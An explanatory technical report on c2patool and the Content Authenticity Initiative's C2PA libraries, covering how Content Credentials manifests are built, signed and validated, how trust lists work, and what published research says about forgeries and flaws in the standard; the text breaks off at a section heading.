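# c2patool and the Content Authenticity Initiative's open-source C2PA libraries

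## The C2PA standard and the family of open-source tools

c2patool is a free command-line program that reads, checks and writes signed records of a media file's history. It belongs to a family of open-source libraries that do the same work inside other software: a core library in the programming language Rust, and companions for web browsers, servers, phones and several other languages. All of them implement a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The code comes from a separate organisation, the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe founded in 2019 and still leads.

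Photographs have carried metadata such as camera model, date and place for decades, but anyone with a free editor can rewrite those fields and leave no trace. People who want to attach information to their work have had no secure, standard way to do it across platforms, and C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the standard, aims to provide one. Generative AI has made the problem more serious, since models now produce photorealistic images and convincing video at scale, as C2PA notes in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

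The remedy is for a camera, editing program or image generator to record what it did to the file and sign that record. Software can later extract what the creator or publisher recorded and check whether anyone has tampered with it since. The software does not run AI detection on the pixels, which IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, is regularly asked about. It therefore cannot identify an AI-made image that carries no such record.

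### Three names that readers mix up

"C2PA" means both the coalition and the standard it publishes. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification firm Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, and the first full specification followed in January 2022, according to C2PA's *News*. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. The coalition sets requirements for the file format and for programs that create or check the records. It leaves others to decide how to build those programs, as C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper answering its critics.

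CAI, one of those others, is a community with thousands of members, many of them news organisations. It promotes the technology and publishes free code for it. CAI writes and maintains c2patool, c2pa-rs and c2pa-web, although all three bear the coalition's name. The distinction matters when c2patool rejects a file, because the file may break C2PA's rules or CAI's tool may have a bug.

"Content Credentials" is the public name for the records and is used with the small "cr" pin on websites. The technical term for one record is "manifest". C2PA also uses "Content Credentials" for the technology as a whole, and now as the title of the specification, so the phrase can mean one record, all the records in a file, or the entire system.

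### One manifest, taken apart

A manifest is a signed package of statements about one file. It has three parts: assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes several assertions, each a single labelled statement. One might give the camera model and location, and another might hold a thumbnail. C2PA lists 20 standard assertions and lets companies define their own, but requires only two in an ordinary manifest. One is an actions assertion, which states what happened to the file ("created", "edited", "published"). The other is a hard binding, which ties the manifest to the file. An image generator would also write a "created" action, with the digitalSourceType field set to trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which means that a generative model made the picture.

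The claim lists the assertions. For each one, it records an address inside the manifest and a cryptographic hash, a short number that is computed from the data and changes if even one bit of the data changes. The claim also identifies the hardware or software that produced it. The camera then signs the claim with a private key to produce the claim signature.

The signature directly covers only the claim and protects everything else through the hashes in the claim. If a forger edits the location assertion, it no longer matches its hash. If the forger also updates the hash, the signature no longer matches the claim, and creating a new signature as the camera requires the camera's key.

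The signer is responsible for only some of the statements in a manifest. The current form of the claim separates "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, from "gathered" assertions, which came from elsewhere in the workflow, such as a caption that somebody typed, and are not attributed to the signer. The hard binding can protect a GPS position in the photograph's ordinary metadata from later changes, but the signer has asserted that position only if the signing program also copied it into a created assertion.

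The photographer then opens the picture in an editing program, crops it and pastes in a logo. The program writes a second manifest that lists two ingredients, which is C2PA's term for earlier files used to make the current one. The photograph is the parent ingredient because it is the file she edited, and the logo is a component. C2PA also allows for inputs, which helped make the file but are not part of it, such as the prompt for an image generator.

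The editor normally copies the photograph's old manifest into the new file alongside its own. Together, the manifests form the manifest store, and the last one is the active manifest, which describes the current file. Only the active manifest's hard binding can match the file's bytes, since the uncropped photograph is no longer there to test. Only the signed record of the earlier stage survives. A later signer may remove certain assertions from that record, such as a location that would endanger a source, but must declare the removal in the new claim and can't rewrite what the earlier signer stated.

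C2PA built all this from existing parts where it could. Four of them turn up constantly in the tools' documentation:

- JUMBF, the JPEG universal metadata box format, is the container: a nest of labelled boxes that holds the manifests and gives every assertion an address.
- CBOR is the data encoding, a compact binary relative of the text format JSON, and most assertions and the claim itself use it.
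- COSE is the signature format. It fixes how a program signs CBOR data and where it stores the result.
- X.509 certificates, the kind that secure websites use, link the signing key to a named organisation or product.

A certificate by itself proves little, because anyone can make one. Whether to trust it depends on trust lists, which this report covers along with file validation.

### Hard bindings and the hole in the middle

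The hard binding is a hash of the file's own bytes. The hash is stored in the manifest, which is usually embedded in the file. If an embedded hash covered the whole file, adding it would change the bytes it was computed from.

C2PA solves this with an exclusion range, a declared stretch of bytes that the hash skips. The sample assertion in the specification has a range that starts at byte 9,960 and runs for 4,213 bytes. With that range, a program signing a 100,000-byte PNG image would hash bytes 0 to 9,959, skip the manifest store, and continue from byte 14,173 to the end, so that one hash covers 95,787 bytes. If someone changes a single pixel value, a checking program computes a different hash and the binding fails. If someone changes an assertion inside the excluded range, this hash still matches, but the assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim.

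The signing program cannot determine the manifest's final size until after signing, so it first writes zeros and spare padding, then fills in the real positions. Someone could later alter the padding without causing any check to fail. C2PA therefore makes the signing program responsible for ensuring that no change to excluded bytes can alter how the file is interpreted. It also prefers a single exclusion range, which leaves less room for hidden data.

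In a PNG, the exclusion range must also include the block's length and type fields, which come just before the manifest data. C2PA has a similar rule for the length field in TIFF images, and the reason given there is that a later addition can lengthen the manifest store, which changes the length field too.

Hashing byte ranges works on any kind of file, but C2PA now recommends it only for formats that don't divide into blocks. For JPEG, PNG and GIF, C2PA recommends hashing the file's named blocks individually or in groups. MP4 video has its own method, and another method covers collections of files, such as a folder of training data for an AI model.

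These hard bindings are all strict, so resizing a photograph for phone screens breaks the binding just as a forger's edit would. For such cases C2PA has soft bindings, which are invisible watermarks or fingerprints of the visible content. They can survive resizing and help someone find a lost manifest in a database. A soft binding cannot replace a hard one, because it doesn't show that the bytes are unchanged.

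### From three tools to a family

The CAI released its first code in June 2022, a few months after the first C2PA specification. In *CAI Releases Suite of Open-Source Tools to Advance Digital Content Provenance*, Parsons described three products. A JavaScript kit let web developers display Content Credentials in a browser. c2patool let developers create, verify and explore manifests from the command line, or wrap the program in a service. The Rust library was for people building their own desktop, mobile or server applications.

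The current family is larger and more closely linked. Its core is the repository c2pa-rs, which holds c2patool and the Rust library, published as c2pa. The library creates, signs, embeds, reads and validates manifests, and c2patool provides a command-line interface to it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* shows how closely c2patool follows the library. Many entries record only a move to a newer c2pa-rs, and one release in February 2025 was made only to pick up the library's latest changes.

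Programs in other languages reach the Rust code mainly through a C interface or WebAssembly. Nearly every programming language can call the C interface, and the Python, C++, iOS and Android libraries are wrappers around it. WebAssembly is a format that lets browsers run compiled code. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *c2pa-js*, a package named c2pa-wasm uses it to bring the Rust library to the browser and powers c2pa-web, the package web developers are meant to use. The server package, c2pa-node, installs a compiled binary instead of using WebAssembly.

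| Package | Route to the Rust code | Job it suits |
|---|---|---|
| c2patool | Built directly on the library | Inspecting or signing files by hand or from a script |
| c2pa (Rust library) | It is the core | New desktop, mobile or embedded software in Rust |
| c2pa-web | WebAssembly | Working with Content Credentials on a web page |
| c2pa-node | Compiled binary | Reading and signing on a Node.js server |
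| c2pa-python | C interface | Python scripts and data pipelines |
| c2pa-cpp | C interface | Existing C++ applications |
| iOS and Android libraries | C interface | Camera and photo apps |

c2patool is well suited to a first look at a file because it needs no programming. The manual page *C2PA command line tool* explains that it can print a summary in JSON or a more detailed low-level report. A library is better for a program that handles manifests constantly. The mobile libraries are easy to overlook because the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) omits them from the list of repositories in its *Community resources*. The same page links to a third-party PHP library that CAI has not vetted. The PHP library uses a small server built on c2pa-node for signing, so it also runs the Rust code.

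c2patool and c2pa-web use the same core code, so checking a file with c2patool and then on a page built with c2pa-web does not give two independent results. The results can still differ because each package includes whichever version of the core its maintainers last built in.

The core implements only "a subset" of the specification, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA Rust library*. It also implements the identity assertion of the Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body whose format links a named person or organisation to a manifest. It supports "several common" assertions and hard bindings, which is vague, so a developer who needs an unusual one should test for it before building on the library.

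New parts of the standard have also taken very different lengths of time to reach c2patool. C2PA introduced the second version of the claim in January 2024. c2patool gained it in January 2025 and began writing it by default that August. But the validation rules of version 2.2, from May 2025, reached c2patool within about a month. C2PA allows a checking program to ignore constructs it doesn't support and process the rest, so an old copy of c2patool may show less than a new manifest contains.

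### Why old tutorials go wrong

CAI has moved its code often, and a web search readily turns up instructions that point to old locations. c2patool had its own repository until version 0.10.0, released on 12 December 2024, when its source moved into c2pa-rs. Anyone who follows an older guide and builds from the original repository gets a program two years out of date. The same release switched c2patool to a new programming interface, with one component for building manifests and another for reading them. In September 2025 the maintainers deleted the older interface, known as v1_api, so Rust examples written for it no longer compile. The code for identity assertions was also a separate package until it joined the main library in May 2025.

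The JavaScript libraries are more confusing because the name c2pa-js has been reused for different code. It originally referred to the repository for the first browser kit. CAI has deprecated that code, which is now in c2pa-js-legacy. The current c2pa-js is a different repository that holds c2pa-web and, since June 2026, the Node library, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI JavaScript library*. The Node code was previously in c2pa-node-v2. A tutorial that refers to "c2pa-js" may therefore mean either the old or the current repository, and its date is the quickest clue to which.

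## Creating and signing a manifest

Suppose a developer runs a service that uses an AI model to generate images from users' prompts. The service saves a picture of a lighthouse as `lighthouse.png`, and the developer wants the file to carry a signed statement that an AI model made it.

c2patool reads the contents of a new manifest from a manifest definition, a JSON file that spares the developer from writing the binary format by hand. A short one will do here, saved as `lighthouse.json`:

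```json
{
  "title": "Lighthouse at dusk",
  "claim_generator_info": [
    { "name": "Example Image Service", "version": "2.1" }
  ],
  "assertions": []
}
```

The developer then runs:

```shell
c2patool lighthouse.png \
  --manifest lighthouse.json \
  --create trainedAlgorithmicMedia \
  --output lighthouse-signed.png
```

The list of assertions can stay empty because `--create` adds the "created" action and its source type. Without `claim_generator_info`, the library would by default be listed as the software behind the claim. The output needs the same file extension as the input because c2patool does not convert between formats.

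This syntax follows the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using C2PA Tool*, the manual for version 0.26.68 from June 2026. Adobe had released version 0.27.11 by August, so users of newer versions can check the options against `c2patool --help`.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) says that the "created" action for a new AI-made file should give the source type, the time of creation and the generating software. The manual for `--create` mentions only the source type. A developer who needs all three can write the whole action into the manifest definition and still use `--create`, because the library adds its own "created" action only if the definition lacks one. An optional `c2pa.ai-disclosure` assertion can also name the model.

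The sample definition that accompanies the manual is a poor starting point. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *c2patool 0.26.68*, it sets `claim_version` to 1, which produces the old form of the claim that the Initiative's *Release notes* advise against generating.

### From the command to the signed file

c2patool passes the definition to the Rust library, which builds the assertions. For the lighthouse, the main one is the actions assertion with its single "created" entry. The hard binding has to wait, because the library has nothing to hash until it knows where the manifest will go.

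The library first reserves space by inserting a placeholder manifest into the PNG. It has to allow a generous estimate for the size of the signature block. A signature made with the default algorithm, es256, takes only 64 bytes, but the block also holds the certificate chain and perhaps a timestamp.

The library excludes the placeholder's byte range, hashes the rest of the file, and records the result in the hard-binding assertion. It still hashes PNG files by byte range by default, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Embeddable signing API*, although C2PA now recommends hashing them block by block. The `prefer_box_hash` setting selects the newer method.

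The library can now assemble the claim and pass its bytes to the signer, which never receives the picture. The signer returns a signature, which the library packs together with the certificates. If the definition includes a `ta_url`, the address of a time authority, the library also requests a timestamp, which requires a network connection. The timestamp lets someone later confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, even if it has since expired.

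The library then pads the finished manifest to the length of the placeholder and writes it into that space. Nothing else in the file moves, so the hash still matches.

Finally, c2patool validates what it has just written. The Content Authenticity Initiative turned this check on for all builds in May 2026; before that it ran only in test builds. The option `--no_signing_verify` skips it to save time. The sample command in *Use C2PA tool*, from the certificate authority DigiCert, includes that option, with a warning about the risk. A service that signs images in bulk might accept the risk, but its users may then be the first to discover a faulty signature.

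### Create, edit and update

By default, c2patool treats its input as an existing file that somebody has edited, so the same command without `--create` records a different history for the same PNG.

| | With `--create trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | With no flag |
|---|---|---|
| First action | `c2pa.created` | `c2pa.opened` |
| Source type added by c2patool | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | None |
| Parent ingredient | None | The input PNG |
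| Recorded history | A generative model made this picture | The service opened a picture that already existed |

The two files have identical pixels, and both signatures can be valid. But C2PA treats the source type as the main machine-readable signal of AI-made content. A website that looks for this signal before showing an "AI-generated" label would find it only in the first file.

The default can also cause problems for scripts written before May 2026. Until then, c2patool set no mode and added no parent automatically, so developers wrote the "created" action into the definition and ran the command without a flag. The example in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Manifest definition file* still has that form. It now produces a conflict, because the definition declares a new work while the default adds a parent and an "opened" action. Adding `--create` removes the conflict.

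c2patool has no means of checking the declaration. With `--create digitalCapture`, the same command would record the lighthouse as a camera photograph.

Edit mode suits what happens to the picture next. Suppose a designer crops the signed lighthouse in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials and saves it as `lighthouse-cropped.png`. By default, c2patool would make the cropped file its own parent, although the crop has already happened and the old manifest may be gone. The developer should point to the earlier version instead:

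```shell
c2patool lighthouse-cropped.png \
  --manifest crop.json \
  --parent lighthouse-signed.png \
  --output lighthouse-cropped-signed.png
```

The new manifest then includes the AI record as part of the parent's history. C2PA suggests the source type `humanEdits` for the crop. If a model had retouched the picture, the action after "opened" would need one of the AI source types.

If an ingredient has no manifest, for instance because the generator that made it didn't write one, the signing program can put the source type on the ingredient itself. It can't do so if the ingredient refers to its own manifest, because C2PA treats that combination as a validation failure.

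Update mode, selected with `--update`, is for small additions to a file that already has a manifest, such as new metadata. It produces a more compact result than edit mode. The c2patool manual lists re-encoding and format conversion as typical uses, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Intents* forbids any change to the parent's hashed content and any ingredient other than the parent. Re-encoding an image normally changes the hashed content, so edit mode is safer for that.

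### Where to keep the signing key

The commands so far don't specify a signing key. Unless the developer has configured one elsewhere, c2patool signs the lighthouse file with a built-in test certificate. The certificate's private key ships with every copy of c2patool, so anyone can sign with it, and the signature doesn't identify who signed the file.

| Method | Where the private key sits | Suitable for production? |
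|---|---|---|
| Built-in test certificate | In every copy of c2patool | No |
| Key files, environment variables or local settings | On the signing computer, where c2patool reads it | No |
| External program (`--signer-path`) | Wherever that program keeps it | Yes, if the key is well protected |
| Key service or hardware module | Inside the service or device | Yes, with controls on who can use it |

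To sign with their own certificate during development, developers can give the paths to a key file and a certificate file in the definition's `private_key` and `sign_cert` fields. The source code of Adobe's *c2patool 0.26.68* shows that if these fields are missing, the tool tries the environment variables `C2PA_PRIVATE_KEY` and `C2PA_SIGN_CERT`, which must hold the key and certificate themselves instead of file paths. If it still lacks either one, it prints a note and signs with the test certificate. A misspelled variable name can therefore cause an automated service to sign images with the test certificate while every command appears to succeed.

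Signing with a private key stored in a file is unsuitable for production. c2patool loads the key into its own memory, and an intruder who can read the file can copy the key and sign anything in the company's name. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Signing assets with c2patool* therefore recommends using an external program or a remote signing service, so that the key never passes through c2patool.

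The external program has two jobs. c2patool first runs it with `--signer-info`, and the program returns the signing algorithm and certificate chain in JSON. c2patool then runs it again, sends the bytes to sign through standard input, and reads the raw signature from standard output. If the program reports an error or returns nothing, signing fails and c2patool does not retry. The program can be in any language and needs no knowledge of C2PA's format:

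```shell
c2patool lighthouse.png -m lighthouse.json \
  --create trainedAlgorithmicMedia \
  --signer-path ./company-signer \
  -o lighthouse-signed.png
```

The space reserved for the signature also depends on this program. According to the manual's option table, c2patool reserves 20,000 bytes by default with `--signer-path`, and `--reserve-size` changes that amount. But according to the signing guide for the same version, the default is based on the size of the certificate. A program can avoid this uncertainty by returning its own `reserve_size` along with the certificate.

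Moving the key to an external program achieves little if that program reads it from an unprotected file. In production, the program normally forwards the signing request to a key management service (a remote system that stores keys and signs on request) or a hardware security module (a device built to sign without releasing its keys). In DigiCert's example, *Build your own external signer executable*, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of the claim bytes, then identifies itself with a PIN and a client certificate to get a short-lived token that authorises signing for that hash.

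c2patool can also contact a signing service directly. The developer enters the service's address, the algorithm and the certificate chain in a settings file, and c2patool sends the bytes over HTTP. This route doesn't yet work for the identity assertion of the Creator Assertions Working Group, which needs a second signature. An external program can supply that one through `--identity-signer-path`.

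Besides protecting the key, the company must decide who may use it. A signing service receives the claim bytes, which alone don't show whether the picture came from the company's model. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Adding and signing a manifest* warns that, with web pages, anyone with a logged-in session could call the signing service and have it sign any file. It recommends tying each request to the hash of specific content. For the lighthouse image, the simplest safeguard is probably to let only the generation server request signatures, immediately after the model returns an image.

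### Embedded, sidecar and remote manifests

The lighthouse manifest is embedded in the PNG. Embedding is the default and usually the best choice because the manifest travels with the file, but it makes the file larger, and some formats can't hold an embedded manifest.

With `--sidecar`, c2patool writes the manifest to a separate file next to the output file, with the same name and the extension `.c2pa`. Since April 2026 this has worked for any file type. The hard binding still ties the manifest to the output file's bytes, but anyone who shares the output must send both files.

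A remote manifest reduces that problem. The developer gives the future web address of the manifest:

```shell
c2patool lighthouse.png -m lighthouse.json \
  --create trainedAlgorithmicMedia \
  --remote "$MANIFEST_URL" \
  -o lighthouse-signed.png
```

c2patool puts the address in the PNG and produces a `.c2pa` file, which the developer must upload to that address. The PNG stays small, but its record is available only as long as the web server is. Software that strips metadata from the picture may also remove the address. If the developer uses `--sidecar` and `--remote` together, c2patool embeds the manifest after all and adds the address as a second way to find it.

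Streaming video needs different treatment because one video consists of many files. An initial segment describes the stream, and a series of fragments holds the pictures and sound. If the service also made a lighthouse video, the developer could sign it with the `fragment` subcommand:

```shell
c2patool stream/init.mp4 -m video.json \
  --create trainedAlgorithmicMedia \
  -o signed-stream \
  fragment --fragments_glob "part-*.m4s"
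```

The pattern at the end selects the fragments by file name. The fragments must be in the same folder as the initial segment, and the output is also a folder. C2PA's method for this format can use a Merkle tree, which hashes the pieces separately and then combines those hashes step by step into one. A player can then check a piece against the signed record without downloading the rest, which it couldn't do with a single hash of the whole video.

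### The same job in library code

Starting a new c2patool process for each image is wasteful for a busy service. The libraries do the same work inside the service's own program. In Python, the lighthouse job looks like this:

```python
from c2pa import Builder, Context

context = Context.from_dict({
    "builder": {
        "claim_generator_info": {
            "name": "Example Image Service", "version": "2.1"
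        },
        "intent": {"Create": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"}
    }
})
builder = Builder({"title": "Lighthouse at dusk"}, context=context)

with open("lighthouse.png", "rb") as original:
    with open("lighthouse-signed.png", "w+b") as signed:
        builder.sign(signer, "image/png", original, signed)
```

The `Context` holds settings shared across images, and the `Builder` holds the definition of one manifest. The `signer` is an object the program created earlier, either from key files during development or by wrapping a call to a key service. The library calls the create, edit or update mode the "intent". Without an intent, the developer has to write the correct actions and link any ingredients by hand, and mistakes there produce a manifest that breaks C2PA's rules.

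The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Context and settings* explains that one `Context` can serve many builders. Older Rust code used settings that applied to an entire thread. Version 0.79.4 of the library deprecated the calls for those thread-wide settings, which still work but produce compiler warnings.

For c2patool and the Node library, a signer returns a raw signature, and the Rust code wraps it in COSE, the signature format. In c2pa-web, the browser library, the signer must return the complete COSE structure, including certificates. The library provides no encoder for this, so the output of the browser's built-in signing function is not enough. Web developers will usually find it easier to sign on a server.

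`Builder.sign` reads the original and writes the finished copy itself, which is convenient for a PNG. It suits a video converter less well, since that program already has its own code for writing files and may not want to read a huge video again just to hash it. Version 0.77 of the Rust library added the embeddable API for such programs. It splits signing into separate calls:

1. `placeholder` returns a block of the right size, and the developer's program inserts it into the file.
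2. `set_data_hash_exclusions` records where that block is. MP4 files don't need this call because the library finds the block itself.
3. `update_hash_from_stream` hashes everything outside it.
4. `sign_embeddable` returns a signed manifest of exactly the same length, and the program writes it over the placeholder.

A video converter can also hash each piece as it is written and pass the results to `set_bmff_mdat_hashes`, which avoids reading the data a second time. With block-by-block hashing, the program can skip the placeholder and add the manifest as a new block at the end of the process. This control makes the developer's program responsible for the file layout. If it records the wrong position for the placeholder in a PNG, the hash will cover the wrong bytes and the finished file will fail validation.

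## Reading and checking a manifest

Anyone who receives `lighthouse-signed.png` can read its record with the shortest command c2patool has:

```shell
c2patool lighthouse-signed.png
```

c2patool prints the manifests as JSON, along with the results of its checks. For the lighthouse, a reader would look for the "created" action with its source type, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, and then for the name on the signing certificate. Other options give different views of the same data:

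| Option | Output |
|---|---|
| None | JSON summary of the manifests and the validation results |
| `-d` | Detailed report that follows C2PA's internal format |
| `--tree` | Text diagram of the assertions and nested ingredients |
| `--info` | Size of the manifest store, number of manifests, any remote address, and validation errors |
| `--certs` | The certificate chain behind the active manifest's signature |

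The tree is the quickest way to follow a file's history. For the cropped lighthouse, it lists the AI-made original beneath the crop. The detailed report mostly helps developers find which part of a manifest their own program got wrong. With `--output ./report`, c2patool saves the JSON and any thumbnails to a folder, so a person can compare the picture before and after the crop.

If the manifest is in a sidecar file, `--external-manifest` specifies its location. If the manifest is remote, c2patool downloads it automatically, so it may contact a server chosen by the sender when you check a suspicious picture. Setting `remote_manifest_fetch` to false prevents the download. In May 2026, Adobe's security policy for c2pa-rs still listed network calls triggered by manifest data as a known problem. By August, the library had an `allowed_network_hosts` setting, which is empty by default.

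A web page can do the same reading with c2pa-web. In this example, `file` is a picture that the visitor has selected and `anchorsUrl` is the address of a trust list:

```javascript
import wasmUrl from '@contentauth/c2pa-web/resources/c2pa.wasm?url';
import { Context, Reader, createC2pa } from '@contentauth/c2pa-web';

const settings = new Context({
  trust: { trustAnchors: anchorsUrl },
  verify: { verifyTrust: true }
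});

const sdk = await createC2pa({ wasmSrc: wasmUrl });
const reader = await Reader.fromBlob(sdk, file.type, file, settings);
const store = await reader.manifestStore();
await reader.free();
```

The last line releases memory that the browser would not otherwise reclaim. `Reader.fromBlob` rejects files larger than 1 GB. According to the *c2pa-web* documentation, older code that calls `c2pa.reader` no longer works.

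The check runs inside the browser, so the visitor needn't upload the picture, which can matter to a journalist with a sensitive source. McCollum (2026) points out in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* that sites that ask for an upload receive the whole file, its metadata and the visitor's IP address. McCollum also reports that one browser-based checker contacted a server every minute while it was open, so local checking isn't automatically private.

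### How the checks become a verdict

C2PA sets out the checks in this order:

1. Find the active manifest and its claim.
2. Verify the claim signature and assess the signing certificate. Possible failures include `signingCredential.untrusted` and `signingCredential.expired`.
3. Check the timestamp, if there is one.
4. Check any information about whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. A revoked certificate gives `signingCredential.revoked`.
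5. Compare each assertion with its hash in the claim. A changed assertion gives `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch`.
6. Check the ingredients, then their own ingredients, and so on.
7. Compare the file with the hard binding. For a PNG hashed by byte range, a changed pixel gives `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`.

The library sorts the resulting codes into successes, informational notes and failures, then reduces them to one validation state. The source code of Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, from June 2026, gives the exact rules:

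| State | Active manifest | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Meets every condition for Valid, has the success code for a trusted certificate, and has no failures | No new failures |
| Valid | The signature matches and falls within the certificate's validity period; the only permitted failure is `signingCredential.untrusted` | No new failures except `signingCredential.untrusted` |
| Invalid | Anything else | Any other new failure |

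A comment in the same code describes Invalid more narrowly, as a manifest with a faulty structure, but the function also returns Invalid for a readable manifest if somebody has changed the picture.

In the last column, a "new" failure is one that was not recorded when the ingredient was added. When an editing program adds an ingredient, it checks the ingredient and records the results in the new manifest. The library later disregards any failure already in that record, so a picture can be Trusted even though one of its ingredients failed a check before the program used it. Anyone relying on an earlier stage of the history needs to read that ingredient's own results.

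Older scripts often looked for an empty `validation_status` field as the sign of success. The Content Authenticity Initiative now tells developers to read `validation_state` instead. The difference shows up immediately with c2patool's sample picture, `C.jpg`, which carries a signature from the test certificate. In shortened form, the result looks like this:

```json
{
  "validation_results": {
    "activeManifest": {
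      "success": [
        { "code": "claimSignature.insideValidity" },
        { "code": "claimSignature.validated" },
        { "code": "assertion.dataHash.match" }
      ],
      "informational": [],
      "failure": [
        { "code": "signingCredential.untrusted" }
      ]
    }
  },
  "validation_state": "Valid"
}
```

The sample image is intact, since its signature matches the claim and the hash matches the file. It produces a failure code only because the test certificate isn't on the trust list. A script that treats every failure code as evidence of tampering would wrongly report the sample as a forgery.

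### One file, several trust lists

The library checks trust by default but starts with no list loaded, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Configuring SDK settings*. Without a list, no signer can qualify as trusted, however reputable. A user who has downloaded C2PA's official list can supply it like this:

```shell
c2patool lighthouse-signed.png trust \
  --trust_anchors C2PA-TRUST-LIST.pem
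```

The option also accepts a web address, but c2patool then downloads the list on every run. Operators of a service that checks thousands of files will want a local copy, which they have to keep up to date.

The official list contains certificate authorities that issue certificates to products in C2PA's conformance program, which certifies products that create or check manifests. The list had 26 certificates in July 2026, according to Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed*. C2PA keeps a separate list for timestamp authorities.

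The older interim list includes both authorities and individual signing certificates. C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026, so it will receive no new entries, although existing ones remain usable until they expire. Validators, C2PA's term for checking programs, may still consult the list but must show which signatures rely on it, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains.

Suppose the lighthouse service gets its certificate from an authority that is on the official list only. The first row below shows how c2patool's verdict on the same intact file depends on which list it uses. The other rows apply the same rules to other signing certificates.

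| Signing certificate | No list | Official list | Interim list |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an authority only on the official list | Valid | Trusted | Valid |
| Only on the interim list | Valid | Valid | Trusted |
| c2patool's test certificate | Valid | Valid | Valid |

Another trust list covers the test certificates and ships with the library's test files. A developer can load it to see what a Trusted result looks like. In the GitHub issue *Mention SDK trust list for test certs in docs*, crandmck asks for the documentation to distinguish this list from the one on the Verify website, which the existing text did not do.

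Verify, C2PA's public checking site, still uses the interim list, while Adobe's site, Inspect, uses the official one. A person who uploads the new lighthouse picture to both could see a recognised signer on Inspect and an unknown one on Verify, even if both sites are working correctly.

The lists exist because anyone can put any name on a certificate. In late 2023, a writer for the electronics site Hackaday made a certificate in the name of Leica Camera AG and used c2patool to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera. Verify named Leica as the signer and displayed the company's red logo. The writer suspected that Verify only looked for "Leica" in the certificate. The signature matched the certificate, so the cryptography had worked. The error was in Verify, which presented an unchecked name as established.

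That result is out of date. C2PA introduced the interim list to stop unknown signers from appearing as valid on Verify, and c2patool gained its trust options in March 2024. Goedecke downloaded a comparable forgery by Neal Krawetz, a forensics specialist and long-standing critic of C2PA, and found that the checker flagged its root certificate as untrusted. CAI's library also refuses to sign with a self-signed certificate, but a forger can get around this by setting up a private certificate authority to issue the signing certificate. The file will still not validate as Trusted unless somebody adds the forger's authority to the trust list.

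### True signatures on false statements

A trust list can establish who signed a file, but not that the signer told the truth. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 images generated with Stable Diffusion XL. They added an invisible watermark to mark the images as AI-made, then signed copies with CAI's Python library. One version of the manifest declared the AI origin. Another left out the source type and recorded only an edit in a fictitious program called PhotoEditor.

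Both kinds of manifest were cryptographically valid, although the watermark contradicted the second. The researchers created their own certificate chain, so c2patool could rate the misleading files Valid but not Trusted when using the official trust list. However, a company with a certificate on that list could make the same omission, and hash checks would not detect it.

As a remedy, the researchers propose comparing the manifest with the watermark. This method correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including compressed and cropped ones. However, the researchers knew which watermark to look for because they had added it themselves. In ordinary use, a checker would need access to the right detector, and many images have no watermark.

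A Trusted result on the lighthouse means that a recognised signer called it AI-made and that the signed record still matches the file. Readers still have to decide whether to believe the signer. C2PA's specification makes the modest claim that trust is based on the signer's identity. C2PA's public website overstates what the checks can show when it says that "Consumers can trust that C2PA data was captured correctly" because a trusted implementation signed it.

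Someone who wants to hide the lighthouse image's AI origin can delete the manifest, which is easier than forging one. C2PA acknowledges that the standard offers no protection against complete removal. Removal can also be accidental. Goedecke notes that sending a picture through Facebook's messages strips the manifest. The resulting file has no manifest, so none of the three validation states applies to it.

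A missing manifest is also weak evidence. Goedecke cites figures from FotoForensics, Krawetz's image-analysis service, showing that about 600 of the 900,000 images it processes in a year are signed. Those uploads aren't a representative sample of the web, but signed images are so rare among them that a missing signature is normal.

### The Golaszewski study

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) presents the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA. Such an analysis uses mathematical models of a protocol to search for possible attacks. Most of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance program.

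They judged the system against five goals. The first two are C2PA's own, and the researchers added the others:

1. Claim integrity: validators can detect tampering with the credentials.
2. Weak file integrity: validators can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range.
3. Timestamp agreement: the signing program and the validator agree on the timestamp.
4. Validator consistency: validators that use the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict.
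5. Strong file integrity: validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of them. A February 2026 notice for a talk on the same research, UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), had reported that C2PA does achieve tamper-evident assertions. The later paper counts claim integrity as a failure because validators may accept a certificate after its key has been compromised. An attacker with that key can sign a false claim without breaking the cryptography.

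Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone include some of the changes that Golaszewski and colleagues suggested. The researchers say that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

Their published examples use the validators Verify, Adobe's Inspect, Verifieddit, and Proofmode Verify. They give no test result for c2patool. Some of the findings are still relevant to c2patool, because it follows the same specification and has its own settings that affect the outcome.

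The timestamp flaw is in the specification. A timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without invalidating the claim. Verify displayed the researchers' altered dates with no warning that they might not be original. Such a replacement leaves the picture and its assertions intact but can cast doubt on when somebody signed them, which could matter a great deal in court. The researchers suggest putting timestamp evidence inside the signed assertions.

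#### Revoked certificates and the Nikon camera

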